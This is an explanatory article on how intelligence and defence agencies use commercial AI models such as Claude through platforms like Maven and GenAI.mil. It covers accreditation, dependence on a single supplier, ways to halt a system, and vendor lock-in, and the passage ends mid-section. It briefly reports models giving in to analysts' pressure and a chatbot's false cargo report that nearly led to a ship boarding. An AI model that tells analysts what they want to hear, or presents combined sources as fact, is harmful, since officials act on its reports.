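# Government and intelligence agencies' use of AI systems: dependence on a single system and the case for halting it

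## Intelligence work, AI systems and the meaning of dependence

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats, and turn it into reports for the officials who make decisions. They collect far more than their staff can review. Agencies in the United States and elsewhere now pass part of that work to commercial AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, which can translate, summarise and sort material, and answer questions in ordinary language.

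Private companies own these models. An agency that organises its work around one of them can lose it if the system breaks down, the supplier withdraws it, the government bans the supplier, or the agency loses confidence in its output. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) faced this problem in 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the administration tried to ban Claude from government work when the model was already in use on classified military networks as part of the software company Palantir's Maven toolkit. The harm from such a loss depends on which parts of the agency's work relied on the system and how quickly the agency can replace it.

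### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. The US intelligence community's *How the IC Works* divides it into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads that community, gives a five-step version without evaluation. An invented case shows what happens at each step.

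Suppose a satellite image shows a new road and two long sheds in a remote valley, in a country that has been buying missile parts. In the planning step, the president's National Security Council asks whether this is a missile site and when it could be ready. Officials first check what the agencies already hold and find one vague report from three years ago. In the collection step, satellites photograph the valley every day, a listening station intercepts calls between building contractors, an officer abroad meets a driver who delivered cement there, and somebody finds the notice for the road contract in a local newspaper. Officials call this material raw intelligence because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly.

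After a month the agency has 4,000 images and 600 hours of calls, in a dialect that five of its linguists understand. During processing, people and software transcribe and translate the calls, label the images and index everything so that an analyst can search it. If an hour of talk takes four hours to transcribe and translate, the five linguists need about twelve weeks. A model might need an afternoon, which makes processing an obvious place to use one.

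In the analysis step, an analyst compares the bends in the road with the length of known missile carriers, checks the calls against the driver's account, and considers whether the sheds belong to a mine instead. She may use an AI model to find passages or draft a summary. She concludes that the site is probably for missiles and could be ready within a year. In the dissemination step, the report goes to the Council and perhaps into the President's Daily Brief. A reader asks where the missiles will come from, and the cycle starts again. Evaluation, the check on whether the work was relevant, accurate and on time, continues throughout.

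Each step relies on the one before. The analyst does not know the dialect and works from the translation, so if a model has mistranslated "crane" as "launcher", the error can reach the president in fluent English.

### The layers under an AI tool

What the analyst sees as one tool on her screen is a stack of parts, usually with several owners.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually owns or employs it |
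|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations | A cloud company, which buys them from a designer such as Nvidia |
| Cloud | Provides the computers and storage | A company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Oracle |
| Model | Turns a request into an answer | A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google |
| Platform | Holds the agency's data, controls who may see it and passes requests to models | A software company such as Palantir, or the agency itself |
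| Data | The images, intercepts and reports | The agency |
| Analysts | Ask the questions and judge the answers | The agency and its contractors |

Anthropic and Palantir announced a stack of this kind in November 2024. Claude ran inside Palantir's AI Platform with the help of Amazon's SageMaker service. It did so in a Palantir environment that was approved for secret data and used Amazon's cloud. An analyst could get an answer only if all three companies kept their parts working and maintained a working relationship with the government.

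The layers also explain why several products can use the same model. Any number of programs, each with its own screen, instructions and data, can send a model text or images and receive answers. The agency in the example might buy a translation tool from one firm and a report-drafting tool from another without noticing that both run on Claude. If Claude became unavailable, both tools would stop working. A platform can also offer several models, so that an analyst who loses one can switch to another while keeping the same screen, the same data and most of her working habits.

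### Classified networks and accreditation

Much intelligence work cannot use the version of a model that the public uses over the internet. The US government classifies information at three main levels (confidential, secret and top secret) and keeps it on separate networks with no connection to the public internet. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules for commercial clouds that hold military data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sorts that data into impact levels, from Level 2, which includes information cleared for public release, up to Level 6, for secret information. According to Breaking Defense, "Level 7" is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. At Level 6, the supplier must run the whole service on dedicated equipment, and DISA expects that service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version. Microsoft's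 *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists further conditions, including physical separation from customers outside the federal government and citizenship rules for staff with access to the data.

Accreditation is the security approval a system needs before it may run on a given network. For a commercial cloud service, it takes two steps. First, DISA assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization that covers only that service. Then a senior official at the agency that wants to use the service grants an authority to operate and, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition, explicitly accepts the risk. A service that runs on another firm's cloud inherits that cloud's security standing, and DISA warns that the service may lose its authorization if the cloud loses its own.

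An agency that loses a model on a secret network cannot simply open an account with a rival, because the rival's model must run inside the network, in a hosting environment that has been approved. Accreditation assesses whether a service can hold secrets safely, not whether its model is accurate. A model that translates badly may still meet that standard.

### When use becomes dependence

Planners had a vocabulary for the loss of a system long before they had AI models. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, NIST's handbook for agencies preparing for fires, power cuts and broken disks, define three quantities:

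- *Maximum tolerable downtime* is the total time for which the responsible official will accept that a piece of work stands still.
- *Recovery time objective* is the longest time that a system can be unavailable before the effect on other systems, and on the work they support, becomes unacceptable.
- *Recovery point objective* is the moment before the failure to which the agency can restore its data. It reflects how much recent data the agency can afford to lose.

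The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because work piles up during an outage and staff need time to catch up. In the handbook's example, which uses hypothetical figures, an office can go 30 hours without preparing a report and 72 hours without processing invoices. A federal directive sets the limit at 12 hours or less for systems that support what the US government classes as essential functions.

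A mirrored system that takes over at once costs far more than a tape backup, but an outage grows more expensive the longer it lasts. Swanson and colleagues advise agencies to look for the point where the cost of recovery balances the cost of the outage. An agency without a standby may therefore have made a reasonable choice, provided that it estimated the cost of an outage honestly.

These terms mostly assume that the same system comes back. A disk fails, staff restore the backup and the office carries on. When a supplier withdraws a model, or an agency stops trusting it, there may be nothing to restore. What counts then is the *time to replace*: how long the agency needs to put an adequate substitute into use, whether that is another model or a room full of linguists. Planners choose a recovery time objective, but they can only estimate the time to replace, since it depends on contracts,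 accreditation and the state of the agency's data. *Dependence* is the condition in which

time to replace > tolerable downtime.

For example, a field office that uses a tool to translate intercepted calls does not depend on it if another approved tool could take over in a day and the office's linguists can cover the urgent calls for three days. This is true even if everyone there uses the tool every hour. The backlog from the missed day does not change this if the new tool can translate two days' worth of calls in a day, because it would catch up by the end of the second day.

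Replacing the system that joins images, calls and reports for the analysts watching the missile site might take seven months: two to choose a supplier and sign a contract, three to install and accredit the new system, and two to reconnect the data, test the results and train the staff. The agency can do without the system on this mission for a week. Seven months is about thirty weeks, so the agency would do this work badly or not at all for about twenty-nine weeks beyond that limit. The estimate doesn't need to be precise to show dependence, because even a tenth of that time would be three weeks, which is still longer than the agency can tolerate.

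The translation office has less room for error. If the other tool turns out not to be approved for the secret network, switching would take months instead of a day, and the office would depend on a system it had regarded as a convenience. An agency can become dependent on a system without altering it, because the downtime it can tolerate may also shrink. A week without news of a half-built site may do no harm in a quiet year, but in a crisis the limit may be a few hours.

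Heavy use is easier to measure than dependence, and officials publish figures for it. The War Department's May 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reports that over 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts. These figures don't show how long any mission could manage without the platform, and many of the prompts may concern memos that people could write themselves. A tool with a dozen users can matter more if they have no other way to read a certain kind of signal. The department also claims that its staff are cutting many tasks "from months to days". It offers no examples, but the claim bears more directly on dependence than the number of users does, because without the platform those tasks would take months again.

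### Dependence on a model, a platform, a supplier or a state

An agency can have plenty of choice at one layer and none at another. If it depends on a *model*, it may be able to end that dependence by connecting a different model to the same platform. Dependence on a *platform* is usually harder to end, because the platform holds the data, the access rules and the links to other systems, and the agency must move or rebuild all of these before it can use a new one. An agency that depends on a *supplier* can lose several products in one dispute, even if the products have no technical connection. An agency depends on a *foreign state* when that state's government has legal power over every supplier the agency could use, so switching between them gives no protection against that government.

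The Pentagon's response to its dispute with Anthropic shows why it helps to distinguish between these. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on classified Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a party to the dispute, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported, and the Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having more suppliers should shorten the time needed to replace a model, but only once their models run on the classified networks. The Pentagon gave no date for that, and some of the companies were still finalising the details.

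The agreements do less to reduce dependence on platforms. Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir's toolkit, but Palantir is not one of the eight companies, and a backup model is of little use to an analyst if a single platform holds all the data she needs to ask it about. All eight companies are also American, which is not a problem for the Pentagon, but an allied country's agency could sign with all of them and still depend on decisions made in Washington.

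### Three kinds of halt

Stopping a system can mean three things, and each affects a dependent agency differently. *Suspension* stops the system temporarily and leaves it in place, so that staff can switch it on again. The missile analysts can manage for a week without their system, so they could tolerate a five-day suspension to examine a suspected fault, but not a five-week one.

A *phase-out* stops the system in stages, as in the Pentagon's 2026 phase-out of Claude. The old system keeps working while the agency prepares a new one, so a phase-out is the natural choice when replacement takes a long time. Whether it works depends on the deadline. If the agency gets six months' notice for a system that takes seven months to replace, its analysts have no system for about thirty days, over three weeks longer than they can manage without one. And if the agency is halting the system because it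 no longer trusts it, a phase-out means working for months more with a system it has judged unsafe.

*Dismantling* stops the system permanently and removes it, or its data, from the network. An agency that changes its mind must reinstall the system and may have to repeat the accreditation. An agency that dismantles a system must also decide what to do with the work it has already produced. The translations of the contractors' calls, for example, remain in the agency's files on the valley after the model is deleted, and analysts writing the next report will look there first.

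## What intelligence and defence agencies use AI for

Intelligence and defence agencies use two kinds of model for most of their AI work. A computer-vision model finds and labels objects in pictures, such as a truck in a satellite image. A language model such as Claude or GPT reads and writes text. The Pentagon began using computer vision on drone footage in 2017, years before language models were available on its classified networks.

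### From collection to report

The oldest reason for using AI is the volume of material to review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more drone cameras than analysts to watch the video, and some footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

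Agencies can use computer-vision models to sort imagery. A model draws boxes around objects in each picture and labels them, or counts the vehicles. An analyst then confirms or corrects the labels, concentrating on the pictures the model flagged. She may not notice what the model missed, because she may never open an image in which it found nothing. Language models can sort intercepted messages in a similar way, by picking out those that mention a given person or place.

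Intelligence agencies use AI to translate recordings and texts into English, and a linguist should then check the most important passages. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in 2025, some of them for translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how much correction those translations need.

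Analysts use AI to search their agency's files. An analyst asks a question in ordinary language, software finds passages that seem relevant, a model writes an answer from them, and the analyst opens the originals to check it. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool of this kind built by the CIA, by May 2024. Osiris worked only on unclassified material. It wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions through a chatbot. The Pentagon has a similar tool, GAMECHANGER, which searches more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is moving that collection into GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform.

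When a model writes a summary or a brief, its wording may go straight to the reader. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But key judgments are a report's main conclusions, and an analyst who starts from a finished draft sees one answer before forming her own. Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report with no human involvement.

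In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on unnamed sources. One source called the report "entirely false". Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* retells CNN's account, in which a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when the military found the mistake. Neither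 the Pentagon nor the command involved has made a statement.

### Targets and software flaws

An AI targeting system combines detections from images with the positions of friendly forces, aircraft and weapons. It can then suggest what to strike, or rank ways to strike a target that a person has already chosen. An officer approves, changes or rejects the suggestion.

Accounts conflict on how much AI shapes the choice of targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that a group of specialists still draws up target lists "independent of AI", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He said AI helps to decide when to strike by weighing the weather and the position of US and allied forces. But in an October 2026 BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the technology said officials used Claude and other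 language models to identify potential targets. CSIS also describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected. Specialists may well make the final list, but if the BBC and CSIS accounts are right, AI can influence which targets they consider.

Models can also look for weaknesses in software. The model reads a program's code or examines a network and lists suspected flaws. An engineer tests whether the flaws are real and repairs the ones that are. An agency that also breaks into foreign networks can instead keep a flaw secret and use it.

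The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has access to a model with this ability. Katz (2026), citing a report by Axios, writes that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview even after the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted the company. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Most organisations with access use the model to search their own systems for weaknesses, but Axios could not establish how the NSA uses it. There is little public evidence about the NSA's use of AI in general. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the bodies that are reorganising to adopt AI faster.

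### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, and the Maven Smart System is the platform that grew out of it. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the programme in April 2017 to use machine learning to analyse drone video. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Maven's developers built prototypes and tested them continually with their intended users, whereas in conventional military procurement each organisation finishes its part before the next one starts. By December 2017, analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State had a first version. Google, an early partner, left in 2018, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

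Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), which argues that the government should own more of such systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says the company keeps the core software and the government owns the Maven-specific configuration on top of it. Even by his account, the Pentagon can't run its configuration elsewhere without a replacement for the core.

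Control of Maven has moved several times within the Pentagon. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, ran Maven's imagery work and produced its computer-vision models, while the CDAO paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the whole platform to move to the CDAO within 30 days and to become a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury* lists Solsbury as the system's programme director, within the research and engineering organisation that Michael heads.

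The missile site from the earlier example can show how an image becomes a sentence in a brief:

1. A satellite photographs the valley, and the image enters the platform along with drone video, radar data and intercepts. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024.
2. A computer-vision model examines the image and draws a yellow box around a long vehicle near the sheds, with a label.
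3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The platform can then hold the detection as an entry with an object, a place and a time, next to the entries from earlier weeks.
4. The analyst asks a question, such as "How often have long vehicles visited this site since March?" Palantir's AI Platform, the layer of Maven that connects to language models, passes the question and the relevant detections to the model.
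5. The model answers in ordinary language, and may describe a pattern or recommend a next step. A former NGA technology officer for Maven, Sean Batir, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time.
6. The analyst checks the answer and puts it into a brief for her superiors.

In this arrangement, the language model can work from the list of detections without looking at the images. If the computer-vision model labels a mining truck as a missile carrier and the analyst does not correct the label, the language model will count the truck as a missile carrier.

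Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a source in the BBC report on MyJoyOnline who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven. A commander who receives one page sees little of the material behind it, so most of the checking has to happen before the analyst sends it. Maven also has a tool that uses a language model to search the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign governments, which is normally slow.

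Estimates of how many people use the system vary widely. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, put the number of US personnel using it at close to 25,000 in March 2026. Having an account also doesn't imply regular use. In 2024, Central Command had about 13,000 accounts, and about 2,500 of their holders logged in at least a few times a week.

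It is also unclear which language model was used for which tasks. CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions until the 2026 dispute, and the BBC's sources say officials used it in operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, has said that a government version of xAI's Grok, working through Maven, helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

The NGA plans to use AI for more than helping analysts. Its director said in September 2025 that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". The agency still needs many people to label the images from which its computer-vision models learn, and in November 2025 it awarded a contract for this work worth up to $708 million over seven years.

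### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon uses GenAI.mil for office work. The system opened on unclassified networks in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, when the department counted 1.7 million users (Fortune, 2026). Staff use it to write job descriptions, draft reports to Congress and build "agents", small programs that use a model to carry out a set task. Michael told an audience in June that he was talking about "the average employee", not Central Command's fighting forces.

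He also said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". That is hard to reconcile with the CDAO's own figures of 1.6 million total users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the platform's first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average about 62 per user over that period, or between two and three a week.

Some staff find the government's tools much weaker than the ones they can buy. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or other software and offered no way to build agents. The complaint about agents conflicts with the CDAO's count of hundreds of thousands of them. Access may differ between offices, or the official may use "agents"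 to mean something more capable.

An unnamed defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial products. If both are right, the official at home benefits mainly from what the model can access, such as files and email, rather than from a newer model. On classified systems, Michael says that Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and find Grok faster than either. He is a party to the dispute with Anthropic and cited no test.

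### Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. Katz reports that the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In September 2025, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decisions and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years.

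NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations, and aimed to start using it within 30 days. By August, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported that the system was in place across the command. NATO used it in exercises in May and October, but these reports give no results.

Israel's military intelligence has built more of its own tools. Its signals unit, Unit 8200, developed two systems for the war in Gaza: the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Analysts review the Gospel's proposals before passing them to the forces that carry out strikes. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers routinely accepted the deaths of 5 to 20 civilians in a strike on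 one suspected militant. The Israeli military denies this account and says it assesses every strike to limit harm to civilians. The military still relied on outside suppliers, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off one unit's access to some of its services.

### How much AI helps

Most of the figures in public come from officials or from people involved in the programmes.

| Claimed gain | Who makes the claim | Basis |
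|---|---|---|
| An annual report to Congress takes 5 staff hours instead of 200 | Emil Michael, according to DefenseScoop | An example in a speech, which nobody outside has checked |
| Research in policy documents often takes hours instead of months | CDAO | A press release, which nobody outside has checked |
| A targeting team needs about 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | An assessment that CSIS quotes | A comparison of US Army exercises in 2023–2024 with the Iraq war |
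| Computer vision makes targeting ten times faster, and language models make it another five times faster | An unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, according to CSIS | The official's word, which nobody outside has checked |
| One officer can decide on 80 targets an hour instead of 30 | A senior targeting officer who spoke to Manson | The officer's own estimate |

The saving on reports to Congress is plausible, but it is weak evidence about intelligence work. According to TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, Michael considers these reports repetitive and thinks that only a handful of people read them. A mistake in one is also unlikely to result in aircraft being launched.

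The most striking figure in the table, the comparison of targeting teams, comes from an exercise. The Iraq team worked in a real war two decades earlier, with older sensors and communications, so Maven can't account for the whole difference.

The two estimates of speed imply a fiftyfold increase (ten times five) in what the system can process, but the officer's own rate rose less than threefold, from 30 targets an hour to 80. This cuts the time for each decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. A commander who wants to use the rest of the system's speed needs more officers or has to accept even shorter decisions.

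US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but that figure doesn't measure how many were the right targets. A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times. Supporters of Maven can reasonably argue that a platform that joins such records would help prevent similar mistakes, provided someone has time to read the notes.

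The best evidence would come from giving the same intelligence problems to analysts with and without AI, but public studies of that kind are hard to find. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) used three sets of practice material that require picking out the relevant field reports and working out what an adversary is planning. It tested models alone and with various aids, but did not compare analysts working with and without AI.

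*Beyond Words* (2024) offers a closer comparison, between human experts and five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doing risk analysis. Two experts took 148 and 211 minutes, and the models took between 1 and 21. Human reviewers then spent 38 minutes on average checking an analysis, so even the slowest model and its reviewer together took about an hour. The models' analyses were broader but less accurate overall. Models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy result is a poor guide to current systems. The checking time may have changed less, because a person still has to read what the model wrote.

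Financial analysts also forecast from large amounts of incomplete information. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined reports by analysts who had gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet, and found that forecasts in the AI-assisted reports became less accurate. The information in the reports was as useful as before, since a machine forecaster that used essentially the same information showed no decline. The paper attributes the analysts' loss of accuracy to the platform giving them more material than they could attend to. An intelligence analyst with 179 data sources on one screen could have the same problem.

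Users may also check an AI system's output less as they get used to it. Defense One (2026) reported a finding by Wharton researchers that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results.

The way an analyst asks a question can also affect the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave fourteen advanced models artificial data with a known correct conclusion, first under neutral conditions and then with pressure towards a particular answer. The models that were most often right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. An agency that picks the model with the best accuracy score could therefore get one that is unusually likely to agree with its analysts. An analyst who already suspects that a site is a missile site should also ask the model to argue that it is a mine.

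## How an agency comes to depend on one system

In September 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, he said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because any single model can fall behind its rivals. The department's leaders had apparently not noticed how dependent it was. Michael recalls in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) that after the US raid on Venezuela in January, he asked himself what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next operation. He says he took the question to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

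An agency can come to depend on one AI system through decisions that each made sense. It adopts the first approved model, connects its data, writes instructions that suit that model, and lets its staff stop doing the work by hand. Each decision makes the system take longer to replace.

### The first model on the classified networks

Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024. Scientific American reports that an arrangement with Palantir later that year made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was also the first to deploy models at the government's National Laboratories and to build custom models for national security customers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Palantir partnership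 is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that officials could also use Claude through Amazon's cloud for top secret data.

In summer 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The following February, the Pentagon was still using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

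Accounts differ slightly on whether Claude was the only AI system available for the Pentagon's classified work. Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, wrote in March that until recently it was the only one able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and Ma agrees. But Fortune (2026) called it "one of the few" in late February, and an official quoted in Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* said Grok was already on board. These accounts are compatible if xAI had reached an agreement but few people could use Grok on a classified network yet. The claim that Claude was the only system also applies only to advanced language models, since Maven had used computer-vision models for years.

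The first model approved has an advantage because accreditation takes months. While Claude was the only approved model, any office that wanted a language model for secret work had to build on Claude. Each office that did so gave the Pentagon more reason to keep Claude and less reason to approve a second model that nobody was using yet. A rival approved later would have had to replace a working system.

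Anthropic also provided forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's staff and fit the product to their tasks. Michael acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded" and that rivals had been slower to provide such engineers. Another official told Axios that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Anthropic may be ahead partly because it was first, since a supplier whose model is already used on classified work has more chances to learn what the work requires.

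### Chips too old for the rival's model

A model can run on a classified network only if the network's own data centres have suitable chips. In May 2026, the NSA and the CIA did not have enough of them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article citing current and former officials, the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip. The shortage made it hard for the agencies to use or even test those versions on their classified clouds. Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation.

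The agencies therefore had much less choice of supplier in practice than they had formally. To get around the shortage, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An office that loses access can't switch to the latest ChatGPT if its network has no chips that can run it.

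The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to build facilities for the new chips. That is equal to more than a tenth of the $78.1 billion that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, the main US intelligence budget, for 2026. In May the request still needed approval from Congress, and there is no public confirmation that Congress has since approved it. While the request was pending, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. The House intelligence committee has approved a bill for 2027 that adds investment in AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, but such a bill authorises programmes without funding them.

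Spending more money would not end the shortage quickly. Grace Blackwell chips need large amounts of electricity and liquid cooling, and suppliers can't simply convert a commercial data centre to hold secrets. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate agreement before it could use ChatGPT on any chip. Some of these steps can overlap, but a replacement can't be ready until the slowest one is finished. While they waited, agencies could move some problems to unclassified networks, but they would risk exposing secrets.

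In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres accredited for secret intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). This could give agencies another place to run models. Amazon, whose cloud already hosts most of the agencies' classified models, offered the agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). The credits make computing cheaper for now, but whatever the agencies build with them will be on Amazon's cloud.

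### Data on someone else's platform

The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Palantir's platform would be harder to replace than Claude, mostly because of the data.

An agency owns its images and intercepts, but the platform adds links and access rules to them. In the missile example, the platform links the entry for the long vehicle near the sheds to the original image, to earlier sightings and perhaps to an intercepted call. Each item has rules on who may see it. If the agency changes platforms, it can copy the image as an ordinary file. The links and access rules are harder to move because they are written in the platform's own terms, and another platform may have no equivalent. Someone has to translate them and then check that nobody can see secrets they aren't cleared for.

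Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web alongside the tools that analyse it, as Toh and Mullins describe. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how long a move to another platform would take, because that depends on the format and completeness of what Palantir would hand over.

Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, runs a cloud on Microsoft Azure for 15 internal customers, who use it for work such as weapons testing, war games and tracking which ships are ready for sea. In 2025 NAVSEA had to explain why it wanted to give Microsoft a new contract without competition. It wrote in its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* that moving to another cloud would take at least 36 months.

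The reason was that the command had built its system with Microsoft's own services for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and the transfer of data between unclassified and secret networks. Another supplier would have to rebuild the system "from the ground up" and take it through accreditation again. The command would also have to pay for the old system while engineers built the new one. Amazon, Google and Oracle confirmed that they could not support the full system as it stood or in the time available.

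NAVSEA had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it needed to justify a contract without competition. The rivals' answers support its case, but the rivals were asked about the existing design on the existing schedule, and a company given three years and a freer design might have answered differently. G2 Ops, an outside company that had held the previous contract, challenged the award. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, rejected the protest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026). G2 Ops then sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026). The lawsuit concerns the rules of a small-business research programme, so it may not settle whether 36 months is a fair estimate.

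The new contract lasts one year, with options for two more. If a move takes at least 36 months, the command would have to start on the first day of the contract to have any chance of finishing before it ends. Otherwise, Microsoft will again be the only practical choice. *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that NAVSEA plans to make future software more portable by using open "containers", which package a program with everything it needs to run. The plan does little for what the command has already built.

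The original 2021 contract was awarded competitively, but four years of building on Azure left no choice at renewal. The problem is specific to this part of the Navy. The same command gave Amazon an order worth $76 million, more than Microsoft's $65 million, and the Navy department also buys cloud services from Google and Oracle (Gamboa and Nguyen, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*, 2025). A large organisation can have four cloud suppliers and still have 15 teams that can't leave one of them. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of cloud contracts awarded without competition, which may show how common this is (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the DoD's Sole Source Awards for Cloud Computing*, 2026).

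### Prompts, tests and connected software

A team that has used a model for a year has usually built several things around it. These can make the model harder to replace than it looks, even though other models take in and return text in much the same way.

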